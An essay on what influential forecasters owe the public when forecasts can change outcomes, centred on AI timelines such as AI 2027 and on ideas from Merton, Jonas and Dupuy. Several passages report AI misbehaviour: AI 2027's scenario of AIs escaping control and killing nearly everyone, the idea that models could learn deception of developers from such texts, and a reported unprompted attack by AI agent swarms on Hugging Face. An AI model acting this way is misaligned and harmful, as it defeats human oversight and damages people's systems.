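# What influential forecasters owe the public when their forecasts can change events

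## How a public forecast can change what it forecasts

Forecasting a solar eclipse has no effect on the eclipse, but a forecast about human affairs can change what happens because people can read it and act on it. If enough people do so, or a few powerful ones, the forecast helps cause the event or helps prevent it. An influential forecaster is a person or group whose audience is large or powerful enough for this to happen. Since the early 2020s, influential forecasters have included several people who publish dates for the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence, and there is now a dispute about what they owe the public that acts on those dates.

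The standard example of a forecast that affects events is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 where a rumour of insolvency spreads among depositors. Much of the bank's money is in liquid form, but no bank can pay all its depositors at once. As people withdraw their money, the queue grows and frightens others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. He also noted that whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

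### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if their belief makes the event less likely. Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, where he used the name "suicidal prophecy". Both are examples of performative prediction, the general term for predictions that causally affect what they predict.

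Ordinary software makes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, and the visitor clicks on it. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives both examples and traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would provoke activity that invalidated it. Later economists replied that, under certain conditions, some forecast stays correct even after everyone has reacted to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital cases with higher stakes. If a model estimates that a patient has a high risk of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and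 the patient dies. If a model estimates that a discharged patient has a high risk of returning to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well.

Merton's definition was narrower than the one above, since he required the belief to be false at first. That fits the bank, which was solvent on the Wednesday morning, but it fits a date for advanced AI badly, because nobody can check in 2025 whether "2030" is already true or false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, met the same difficulty in other social cases and replaced Merton's requirement with a test of whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted may teach that pupil better, and the pupil does well. If the same teacher's low opinion would have led to a poor result, the belief helped cause the pupil's success, whatever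 the pupil's initial talent. Biggs also required that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on and think their belief merely reflects the facts. This second condition is better dropped for AI timelines, because an investor may know that his money speeds up the technology he is betting on, and the forecast that persuaded him is still self-fulfilling.

A published forecast changes the outcome when people believe it and act on it, and their actions make a difference. Any of these steps can fail. Many people believe forecasts and do nothing about them, and many others act without making any difference. But not everyone who acts has to believe the forecast. In Biggs's step-by-step version of the bank run, the first depositor acts on the rumour, and later ones act partly because they see others withdrawing. Some people in the queue may never have heard the rumour. An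 AI forecast can likewise influence people who have not read it, if they copy people who have.

### Who forecasts AI in public

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, best expressed as a spread of probabilities over dates. Most public timelines concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI about as able as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and the differences matter a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Collectively, the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later, although the two questions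 look nearly equivalent. The form of the question also mattered. On the task question, respondents who gave a year for a fixed probability reached a 50% chance in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a fixed year reached it in 34.

Public timelines come from surveys of this kind and from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which combines many volunteers' probabilities into a running estimate. The heads of the AI companies make forecasts too, usually in interviews and essays, and unlike the other forecasters, they also decide how fast their companies build AI.

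Two documents, one by a single author and one by a small group, have become the usual examples in arguments about the influence of forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States should treat it as a matter of national security. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, presents a scenario almost month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had led a policy group in Washington; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on the hardware estimates; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more readable.

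In the story, AI systems come close to automating all programming early in 2027, and China steals the leading American model. The systems then improve one another until, by the end of the year, they surpass the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down, its AI stays under human control, and a handful of people end up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was not a recommendation and that "our goal is predictive accuracy". Lifland later described a second aim in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that the team chose a story partly because it reaches a wide audience and makes the matter feel more pressing than an abstract argument does.

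*AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its web page within a few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project. The count comes from the authors' own organisation and includes people who may not have read the forecast, so it measures attention better than persuasion.

The title of the scenario also shows why the form of a forecast matters. The *median* date is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The *mode* is the single likeliest date. The two come apart whenever a forecaster thinks the event could come soon but could also take a very long time. Here is an invented forecast for AGI:

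| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| Each year from 2031 to 2035 | 4% | 80% by the end of 2035 |
| After 2035, or never | 20% in all | – |

A forecaster whose mode for AGI is 2027 and whose median is 2029 can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while putting the odds at nearly three to one that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it. The real case of *AI 2027* was similar. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, that 2027 was still his mode, and that other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

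### How a timeline reaches the world

A forecast can most obviously change events through investment. An investor who expects AGI within three years has reason to pay for chips and data centres now, and AI researchers with more chips can run more experiments. The forecast then helps to bring about the progress it predicted. Biggs's example of the investment bubble is a reason for caution. Early investors in a fraudulent scheme are paid from later investors' deposits. These returns make the scheme more credible, and the belief in high returns is correct for a while and then collapses. Rising share prices can similarly seem to investors to confirm an AI forecast, even if the technology hasn't changed. But unlike a fraud, AI investment also buys real machines, so the forecast can affect AI progress as well as share prices.

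A company that thinks a rival is months from AGI has a motive to hurry and to cut back on safety testing. The Hungarian outlet Qubit, in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), repeats an anecdote Kokotajlo told on a podcast. He had asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of that lead. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence about what companies will do, but it shows how an expectation about dates turns into an expectation about how cautious a company can be.

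Governments can fund AI, restrict it, or treat it as a contest with another country. In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian. This suggests that the forecast reached a powerful reader, but not that it changed policy. Merton had already described how two nations that come to think war inevitable can each arm "defensively" against the other, building stockpiles that help to produce the war.

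Workers and students make smaller decisions, but collectively they make many. A student who expects AI to write all software by the time they graduate may choose a different degree. If many students do the same, employers who are short of programmers have another reason to buy AI systems. Other people change their plans to try to prevent what they have read about. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that people were entering AI safety research because of *AI 2027*.

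The last route is specific to AI. Language models learn from very large collections of text, which include forecasts of how AI systems will behave. A model could in principle learn from these forecasts the behavior that the forecasters feared, such as deceiving its developers. The forecasts would then change the AI's character, whether or not they changed when it arrived.

A single timeline forecast can influence events in several of these ways at once, and the effects can oppose each other. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2034 if nobody published a forecast, and a prominent forecaster announces 2030. Investors respond with money that shortens the wait by three years, and legislators respond with rules that lengthen it by two, so AGI arrives in 2033. On balance the forecast was self-fulfilling, because it brought AGI closer, but it was still wrong by three years. If the rules had added three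 years instead of two, AGI would have arrived in 2034 after all, and an observer who looked only at the date would have missed a large change in both the economy and the law.

Forecasts like *AI 2027* complicate matters further because they predict both the arrival of a technology by a certain date and a disaster caused by it. People who believe the date may develop the technology faster, but they may also be more careful with it if they expect a disaster. If they race to build it first, however, they may not take the time to be careful.

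### Cause, fault and future conduct

People who argue about influential forecasters tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the forecast caused the effect, whether the forecaster was at fault, and what forecasters should do from now on.

Whether a forecast caused an event is a question of fact, and Biggs's counterfactual is the right test, though it is hard to apply. Sometimes a bank rumoured to be insolvent fails because it really is insolvent. Similarly, investors and forecasters may be responding to the same progress in AI, in which case the money would have come without the forecast. Stated beliefs can also be excuses. Merton had used a belief in the inferiority of Black Americans as an example, but Biggs doubts that this belief explains why white Americans denied them schooling. Hatred and fear may have come first and the belief afterwards. A company that cites short timelines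 as its reason for haste may also have wanted to hurry anyway.

Whether forecasters are at fault depends mainly on what they knew, how carefully they worked, and which reactions they could have foreseen. A careful forecaster can therefore be blameless for a forecast that causes great harm, and recklessness can be a fault even when the forecast has no effect because nobody believes it.

Lifland said that the name *AI 2027* had helped to focus readers on the year more than the team anticipated. In November 2025 the team added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, and that their medians were later. One can consider the team blameless for the title and still think that the next forecaster, knowing how readers took it, should choose a different one.

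People give four competing answers to these questions. Some hold that forecasters should publish their honest best estimate, with its uncertainty, and that those who react to it are responsible for their own reactions. Defenders of warnings think the purpose of forecasting a catastrophe is to prevent it, so a forecast that proves wrong because people heeded it has served its purpose. A more cautious group thinks some forecasts do so much damage when people believe them that the forecaster should delay them, restrict who sees them, or keep them private. Critics of the practice as a whole see an influential forecast as an exercise of power over which futures people prepare for, and they want to know who holds that power and who can contest it.

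## The case for publishing the honest best estimate

On the first of these views, a forecaster's main duty, however large the audience, is to say what they believe and why, and to let other people decide what to do about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, defended this view in a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, published on jasmi.news as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. When she asked whether his scenario might help bring about what it describes, he compared himself to a passenger on a bus heading for a cliff. He said it would be silly to ask everyone to keep quiet about the cliff in case the driver hit the accelerator.

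### Getting knowledge out of the companies

*What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, anticipated a good deal of what later happened in AI. He told Sun that he mostly wrote down what well-informed people in the field already thought. Dozens of people could have written it, he said, but they were too busy building AI at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic or trying to make it safe. He also called it an open secret that many employees of these companies expect something roughly like *AI 2027*. Sun added that journalists and policymakers depend on whoever will take their calls or write a blog post, so the silence of informed people skews what everyone else believes.

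Kokotajlo's career is an example. The essay promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him about a year later, and Scott Alexander recalled on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He wrote another scenario at OpenAI, but the public never saw it, and the promised sequel came out only after he left.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Daniel Kokotajlo said that *AI 2027* was partly meant to "wake up the world". The heads of the AI companies say openly that they are trying to build superhuman AI within a few years. Many of their researchers believe it, though listeners can easily dismiss it as marketing. Kokotajlo expects the gap between what insiders and the public know to become more dangerous as AI speeds up. If a company had fully automated its own research, he said, it would be unacceptable for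 the public to find out six months later. He would rather have many people argue about where AI is going than leave the matter to the companies and whoever they choose to tell.

But insiders' beliefs may be wrong, as an example from Kokotajlo shows. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in an experiment that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants but believed they were working faster. Kokotajlo called this a hard test for the AI, because the programmers knew their large codebases well and mostly had little practice with the tools. Still, he took it as a reason to discount the claims of company employees who told him that AI had doubled their pace. AI tools have improved a great deal since 2025, so the slowdown may be out of date, but people can still misjudge how much a tool helps them. If the staff of the AI companies share a bias, a forecaster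 who faithfully reports their views will spread it. The duty to give reasons therefore matters as much as the duty to give a date, since outsiders can't check a hunch the way they can check a trend line.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Once a forecast is in writing, readers can hold its author to it. Kokotajlo thinks this is one reason so few people write scenarios. He expected plenty of criticism himself in 2027.

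The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades scoring experts' predictions about politics, is the best-known advocate of this kind of accountability. He and Dan Gardner made the case to a wide audience in *Superforecasting* (2015). Pundits like to say that something "could" happen, which lets them claim credit if it does without having been wrong if it doesn't. Tetlock wants forecasters to define the event, set a deadline and state a probability, so that anyone can compare their accuracy over many forecasts.

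A common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it arrives by then and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A claim that AGI "could well" arrive by 2030 can't be graded because it doesn't state a probability.

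A single score is weak evidence of skill. Even if 60% was the right probability, the forecaster will score worse than someone who said 50% four times in ten, and AGI will arrive only once. Readers therefore have to hold forecasters accountable for a timeline mostly by checking their smaller predictions about the years before AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues made many of these. In their story, by late 2026 the stock market has risen 30% in a year, the leading AI company has an annual revenue of $35 billion, and 10,000 people have joined a protest against AI in Washington. Readers can check all of these soon after that date.

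These predictions still fall short of what Tetlock asks for, because the story gives them without probabilities. It also has JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, but nobody knew, so they picked their best guess and moved on. Readers can check the guess in 2028, but they can't learn from the story how confident the team was.

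Tetlock's method is also limited because it assumes that forecasters don't affect the events they are graded on. But it gives the public some way to tell a good forecaster from a merely confident one. Alexander's review of the 2021 essay shows how this can work. He praised the essay highly but also listed its errors, including a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came and American chip export controls that arrived more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo had expected. Alexander was a colleague by then and not a neutral judge, but readers who distrust his verdict can check the essay themselves.

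### Learning by writing, and by being contradicted

Kokotajlo also recommends writing scenarios because of what they teach the writer. Writing one year by year in 2021 made him ask what chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to be dull and that customers would then demand more personality. For *AI 2027*, the team ran war games in which people played governments, companies and the AIs themselves. In one game, somebody proposed having very capable AIs design a working lie detector. This made a treaty possible, because the American and Chinese governments could question each other's leaders every day about whether they were complying. The president also used the device to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

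This is a good reason to write scenarios, but not much of a reason to publish them. He also learned from writing the unpublished scenario at OpenAI, which showed him that companies that fall behind in the race will find it in their interest to call for safety rules. Publishing a scenario also lets other people disagree with it. Two people who have each written a dated scenario can find where their stories diverge and later see who was right.

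The disagreement that followed *AI 2027* was only partly of this kind. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of them poor in Kokotajlo's opinion. In an August 2026 interview with AXRP, Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland said he was still disappointed that so little good work had built on the scenario, especially since it had drawn far more attention than he expected. He thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that advanced AI could come quickly. He also credited two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, with finding real faults in the team's timelines model. The team then adjusted the model, so publication did improve the forecast.

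### What the authors of *AI 2027* said they were doing

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues stated that their scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation. They added in a footnote that people sometimes mix the two in the hope of making the prediction come true. They said emphatically that they were not doing this and that they hoped the events they described would not happen. The footnote is good evidence of what they wanted, but investors can still act on the predicted date.

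Lifland described the purpose more practically. People often said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how, and a concrete story would give critics and sympathisers somewhere to start. He also acknowledged that a story can be called a best estimate only loosely. If each month brings a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will write a story without one. Yet over two years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

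The team therefore tried to include a realistic number of surprises, even though each one was unlikely, and Lifland suspects they included too few. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to AIs having the goals they have in the story. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of the whole sequence happening as written was extremely small. He saw it as one of many possible paths, and the two endings as a start on describing the others. Some critics, including the researcher Saffron Huang, think readers come away believing the future is settled.

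### Kokotajlo's answer on self-fulfilling forecasts

Sun raised two ways the scenario might fulfil itself. Kokotajlo was not much troubled by the idea that AI systems might learn bad behaviour from reading it, but he said its effect on the people who build them keeps him up at night a bit. He expected AI companies to put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. He thought they would probably also cite it, along with China and their less careful rivals, as a reason for cutting corners on safety.

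He replied that the companies already want to go fast and would find another justification without *AI 2027*, so he doubts that it makes much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also said that the benefits are worth the risk, because people who understand the dangers are more likely to avoid them.

These replies are hard to reconcile. If the scenario can change the public's mind, it is not obvious why it wouldn't change investors' minds too. The companies' own staff plausibly learned nothing new from it because, unlike the public, they already believed in short timelines. But most investors are outsiders like the public, and their money is one of the likeliest ways for a forecast of short timelines to make itself come true. Kokotajlo offered no evidence about investors.

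His case therefore rests mostly on his second reply, which depends on what people do when they hear the warning. His bus has a single driver, who presumably doesn't want to go over the cliff, but AI involves several companies and at least two governments, all watching one another. Some of them may conclude from the same forecast that they have to get there first.

### Trust, and whose choice it is

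A deeper argument for candour doesn't depend on predicting the public's reaction. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 2033, but she announces 2029 because she thinks an earlier date will get safety laws passed. Once readers learn that forecasters do this, they add four years to her date, and her exaggeration no longer achieves anything. But they also add four years to the date of a candid colleague whose median really is 2029, so he can't get his message across. If other forecasters name later dates to calm people down, readers won't know which way to correct and may reasonably ignore all of them. Adjusting a forecast to influence people works only as long as most forecasters don't do it, so anyone who does it reduces the trust that others have earned.

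Even a forecaster who is never caught misstating her estimate takes a decision that belongs to other people. How to respond to a forecast depends on what people value and how much risk they will accept, as well as on the date. A 20% chance of AGI within five years might persuade one legislator to vote for a costly law and leave another unmoved, and neither need be wrong about AI. If the forecaster says 50% to win the vote, she is in effect making the decision for both of them. She may know far more about AI than they do, but that doesn't make her an authority on how much risk their voters should bear.

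A forecaster who hides her real estimate makes it harder for anyone to find her mistakes. This matters even if she expects human extinction and feels that the danger justifies exaggerating by a few years, because she could be mistaken about extinction.

### What candour leaves open

Candour determines what a forecaster should say, but leaves open whether to say it, how prominently, under what title and to whom. The *AI 2027* team worked hard to make their forecast prominent. They commissioned a handsome website, and Alexander helped with publicity. He went on a podcast with Kokotajlo in the hope, as he put it, that his own celebrity would get people to pay attention. None of this was dishonest, but without it far fewer people would have been able to react to the forecast.

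The title is a harder case. The story stayed in 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had slipped, partly because, as Alexander put it, moving it "would be annoying". Lifland likewise said that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander was open about this and subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but many people must have seen the title without seeing the announcement. The team could easily have put the clarification they added in November 2025 at the top of the page in April. If forecasters owe the public candour because people act on what they hear, the title should be as candid as the text.

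The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), raises the same problem in another form. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, an outlet that covers law and national security, that it was a vehicle for the team's policy recommendations. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. The team put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Although the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* have the same form, 2027 was a forecast, while 2040 belongs to a plan that the team thinks will probably not be carried out. When the interviewer said it was hard to tell which parts of *AI 2040* were ideals and which were concessions to what is feasible, Kokotajlo said he felt a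 bit bad about that. The team had noticed the problem before the launch and written a supplement about it, and he thought a delay might have let them do more. He said that everything except the recommendations themselves is a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted the main ones. Most of the document is therefore a conditional forecast, which is honest to publish if readers can see the condition.

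Defenders of publication can reply that a forecaster who stays silent also affects events, because the public then gets its predicted dates mainly from company heads with products to sell. Since forecasters can't avoid affecting events, they say, they should favour openness. This is a good argument for publishing, and for publishing to everyone at once instead of briefing officials or investors who can act before anyone else knows. It is a weaker argument for a publicity campaign, because a forecast is already open if anyone who wants it can find it and examine the reasoning. A campaign is aimed at people who weren't looking for a forecast, and it makes sense only if the forecaster has some idea of what they will do with it. Kokotajlo hopes they will press for AI development to slow down.

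## The case for warnings meant to prevent what they predict

If readers of *AI 2027* brought about the slowdown that Kokotajlo hopes for, his dates would turn out too early and he would be delighted. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended such warnings, writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*. He added that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. The publisher's summary of Jonas's essay *The Heuristics of Fear* says he hoped to become a "Cassandra in reverse". Cassandra, in Greek myth, foretold disasters correctly but nobody believed her, whereas Jonas hoped that people would believe his warnings and so prove them wrong.

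### Jonas on giving the bad forecast priority

Jonas made the argument at length in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). He began by arguing that earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on what people do to their neighbours because few actions had effects much further away. Industrial technology, however, affects the whole planet and people not yet born, and its effects can build up until nobody can undo them. Our power to cause such effects exceeds our ability to predict them, so a government will often have both a hopeful forecast and a gloomy one without knowing which is right.

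Jonas thought that when hopeful and gloomy forecasts conflict, the government should act on the gloomy one. Heeding a false warning would deprive people of some benefit, perhaps only for a time, while ignoring a true one might leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. He compared the choice to gambling. People may stake their own possessions, and sometimes they can't avoid staking other people's, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, because future generations cannot agree to the bet and the present one has a duty to see that they exist. For Jonas, even the prospect of a much better world does not justify the bet, because humanity can survive without the improvement.

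Jonas also considered fear useful, because people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. But hardly anyone spontaneously fears a harm to strangers a century from now, so he thought we have a duty to picture such harms vividly enough to be moved by them.

Jonas's rule is about how to act on forecasts, and it doesn't require forecasters to change them. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can say so, and under Jonas's rule that is enough reason for the government to act. Kokotajlo made a similar point when speaking to Lawfare. He thinks people will most likely lose control of AI if companies race to superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, but he added that even the 10% chance other people give is "pretty scary".

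The rule gives clear advice only when one of the options is safe. Scott Alexander wants AI development to slow down, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* he lists several dangers of going too slowly, even under a treaty. The treaty could collapse, as arms-control agreements have. A country could train a dangerous military AI on chips it had hidden from inspectors. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen before the arrival of more advanced AI that might have helped prevent it. These are bad prognoses too, so a follower of Jonas still has to estimate how likely each one is, the kind of judgement his rule was meant to make less important.

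### Dupuy on treating the catastrophe as real

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), but he thought disbelief was a bigger problem than ignorance. He argued that people often know a disaster is coming and still don't believe it.

Dupuy argued that a future catastrophe doesn't feel real to us because we usually picture the future as a set of branching paths, with the catastrophe on one we can still avoid. He cited the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Successful prevention makes the problem worse, because the catastrophe never happens and people conclude that there was never much to prevent.

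Dupuy proposed that people instead think of the future as already fixed, with the catastrophe in it, and reason backwards from the disaster to what they should do today. He liked to retell a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who don't listen, dresses in mourning and says he is grieving for those who will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that Noah's grief may turn out to be mistaken.

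If people in the parable prevent the flood, it was never the real future, and the belief that moved them was false. This was a problem for Dupuy, who wanted a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct after people have reacted to it. "The catastrophe will happen" doesn't qualify if people react by preventing it. He therefore argued that the forecast should describe a disaster that people will avoid *unless something goes wrong*, and that the possibility of an accident should never disappear. His model was nuclear deterrence, which he thought worked because leaders saw nuclear war as a fate that might befall them, and not merely as a foolish choice.

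This repair makes the forecast more honest but weakens the psychological argument. A disaster that will happen only by accident is once again a possibility, and Dupuy had said that people don't take possibilities seriously. Psychologists would have to study whether people who see disaster as their fate work harder or give up, because the parable can't show which.

### Being effective and being honest

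In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a conflict between warning the public and being honest. He said that scientists were bound to tell the whole truth, including their doubts and caveats, but that as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that, he said, they needed public support and therefore a lot of media coverage, which meant offering "scary scenarios", simplifying, and saying little about their doubts. He thought no formula could solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest.

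Critics often end the quotation there, as if Schneider had recommended exaggeration. But his next sentence was "I hope that means being both." In context, he was describing a pressure on scientists and hoping they could do their public work without giving in to it. He later advised scientists to choose metaphors that convey both the urgency and the uncertainty, and to back up their short statements with longer ones that give the caveats. His critics still have a point about the word "balance", since it suggests that scientists may give up a little honesty if the effect is large enough.

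The AI Futures Project faced a mild version of this dilemma with *AI 2040: Plan A*. Alexander writes that the team moved the story's ending, in which superintelligent AIs help humanity spread to the stars, from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried it would put off policymakers in Washington. Many readers disliked the ending anyway. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he partly wished they had left it out, but also thought people were right to be alarmed and needed to think about it. Moving a strange prediction to an epilogue is compatible with honesty, since readers can still find it, but leaving it out to win votes would have been harder to defend.

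Jonas even wondered whether a severe ecological crisis might call for a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Some of his defenders read this as another warning, meant to frighten people into changing while they still have a choice. But lying is unnecessary under his own rule that governments should act even when the chance of catastrophe is small.

The philosopher Stephen John argues against full openness in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). Most people can't check scientific evidence, so they can learn from scientists only by trusting them. Their trust depends partly on their ideas about how science works, and some of those ideas are wrong. Someone who thinks real scientists never squabble, or never use their own judgement in handling data, may lose confidence in scientists after seeing how research normally works.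 Many people reacted this way in 2009, when hackers released climate researchers' emails. Transparency can lead people to reject a claim that the evidence strongly supports.

John treats sincerity similarly. The public needs to know which claims have met the scientific community's standards of evidence, and a scientist's private opinion is a poor guide to that. A scientist who doubts a well-established result can therefore report it without doing anything wrong.

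One reply to John's argument is that concealment seldom lasts. The emails did so much damage partly because few people knew what ordinary research looks like, and scientists can correct that by showing more of it. A second reply, more important for AI, is that the argument applies only to findings that a community has already tested against shared standards. No such findings exist about when AGI will arrive, so a forecaster who gives a date is mostly offering his own judgement. John's argument may excuse a climate scientist who leaves out the disagreements behind a well-tested result, but not a forecaster who misstates his own median estimate.

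### When the disaster doesn't come

If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was wrong about the danger or the precautions worked.

Epidemic models are the clearest case. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor individuals responded. They described that scenario as unlikely, and their report gave much lower figures for strict measures. Britain locked down a week later, and far fewer people died that spring. Some critics then cited the 510,000 as a failed prediction, even though the scenario it assumed had not occurred.

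Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White and colleagues used this model as their main example in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021). They argued that it may have influenced the epidemic through scientists' advice, government policy, and the behaviour of individuals who heard about it. Their caution was justified, since the British government was also watching hospitals fill up in Italy. But if the model did help bring about the lockdown, nobody can judge it simply by comparing its highest projection with the actual number of deaths.

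People can still check parts of the forecast, even though the uncontrolled epidemic it described never took place. The researchers assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and calculated that about 81% of the population would catch the virus in such an epidemic. For 66 million people, that gives 66,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009, or roughly 480,000 deaths, close to the published figure. Later antibody studies could test the 0.9% assumption. Comparisons with countries that had looser rules also help, although many people there stayed at home voluntarily.

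In some cases every forecast is wrong once people have heard it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always keeps infections low, and without it they always soar. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few infections, a forecast of 10% leads to many, and every other percentage is wrong too. A forecaster can escape this problem, sometimes called the prophet's dilemma, by saying what will happen with distancing and without it.

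Precautions work only some of the time, so the outcome is usually some evidence of whether the danger was real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a danger is real, and that precautions would avert a real danger 80% of the time. If people take the precautions, nothing bad happens if the danger was never real (40%) or if it was real and the precautions worked (0.6 × 0.8 = 48%). After a year without harm, she should lower her estimate that the danger was real only slightly, to 0.48 ÷ 0.88, or about 55%. Now suppose everyone ignored the warning, and a real danger had only a 10% chance of passing harmlessly. After a year without harm, her estimate should fall to 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or about 13%.

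When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is unfair to call the forecaster wrong without asking what people did in response to the warning. But careless alarmists can always excuse a false alarm by claiming that people listened. A forecaster who wants credit for preventing a disaster should be able to name the precautions people took and show that those precautions could have prevented it.

### Amodei's warning

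In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a warning of this kind, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

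He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei doesn't follow Jonas's rule. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He also thinks that not building AI at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. His view is even further from Dupuy's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the odds. Dupuy would agree that people's choices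 matter, but he would expect people who feel in control of the odds to put off acting.

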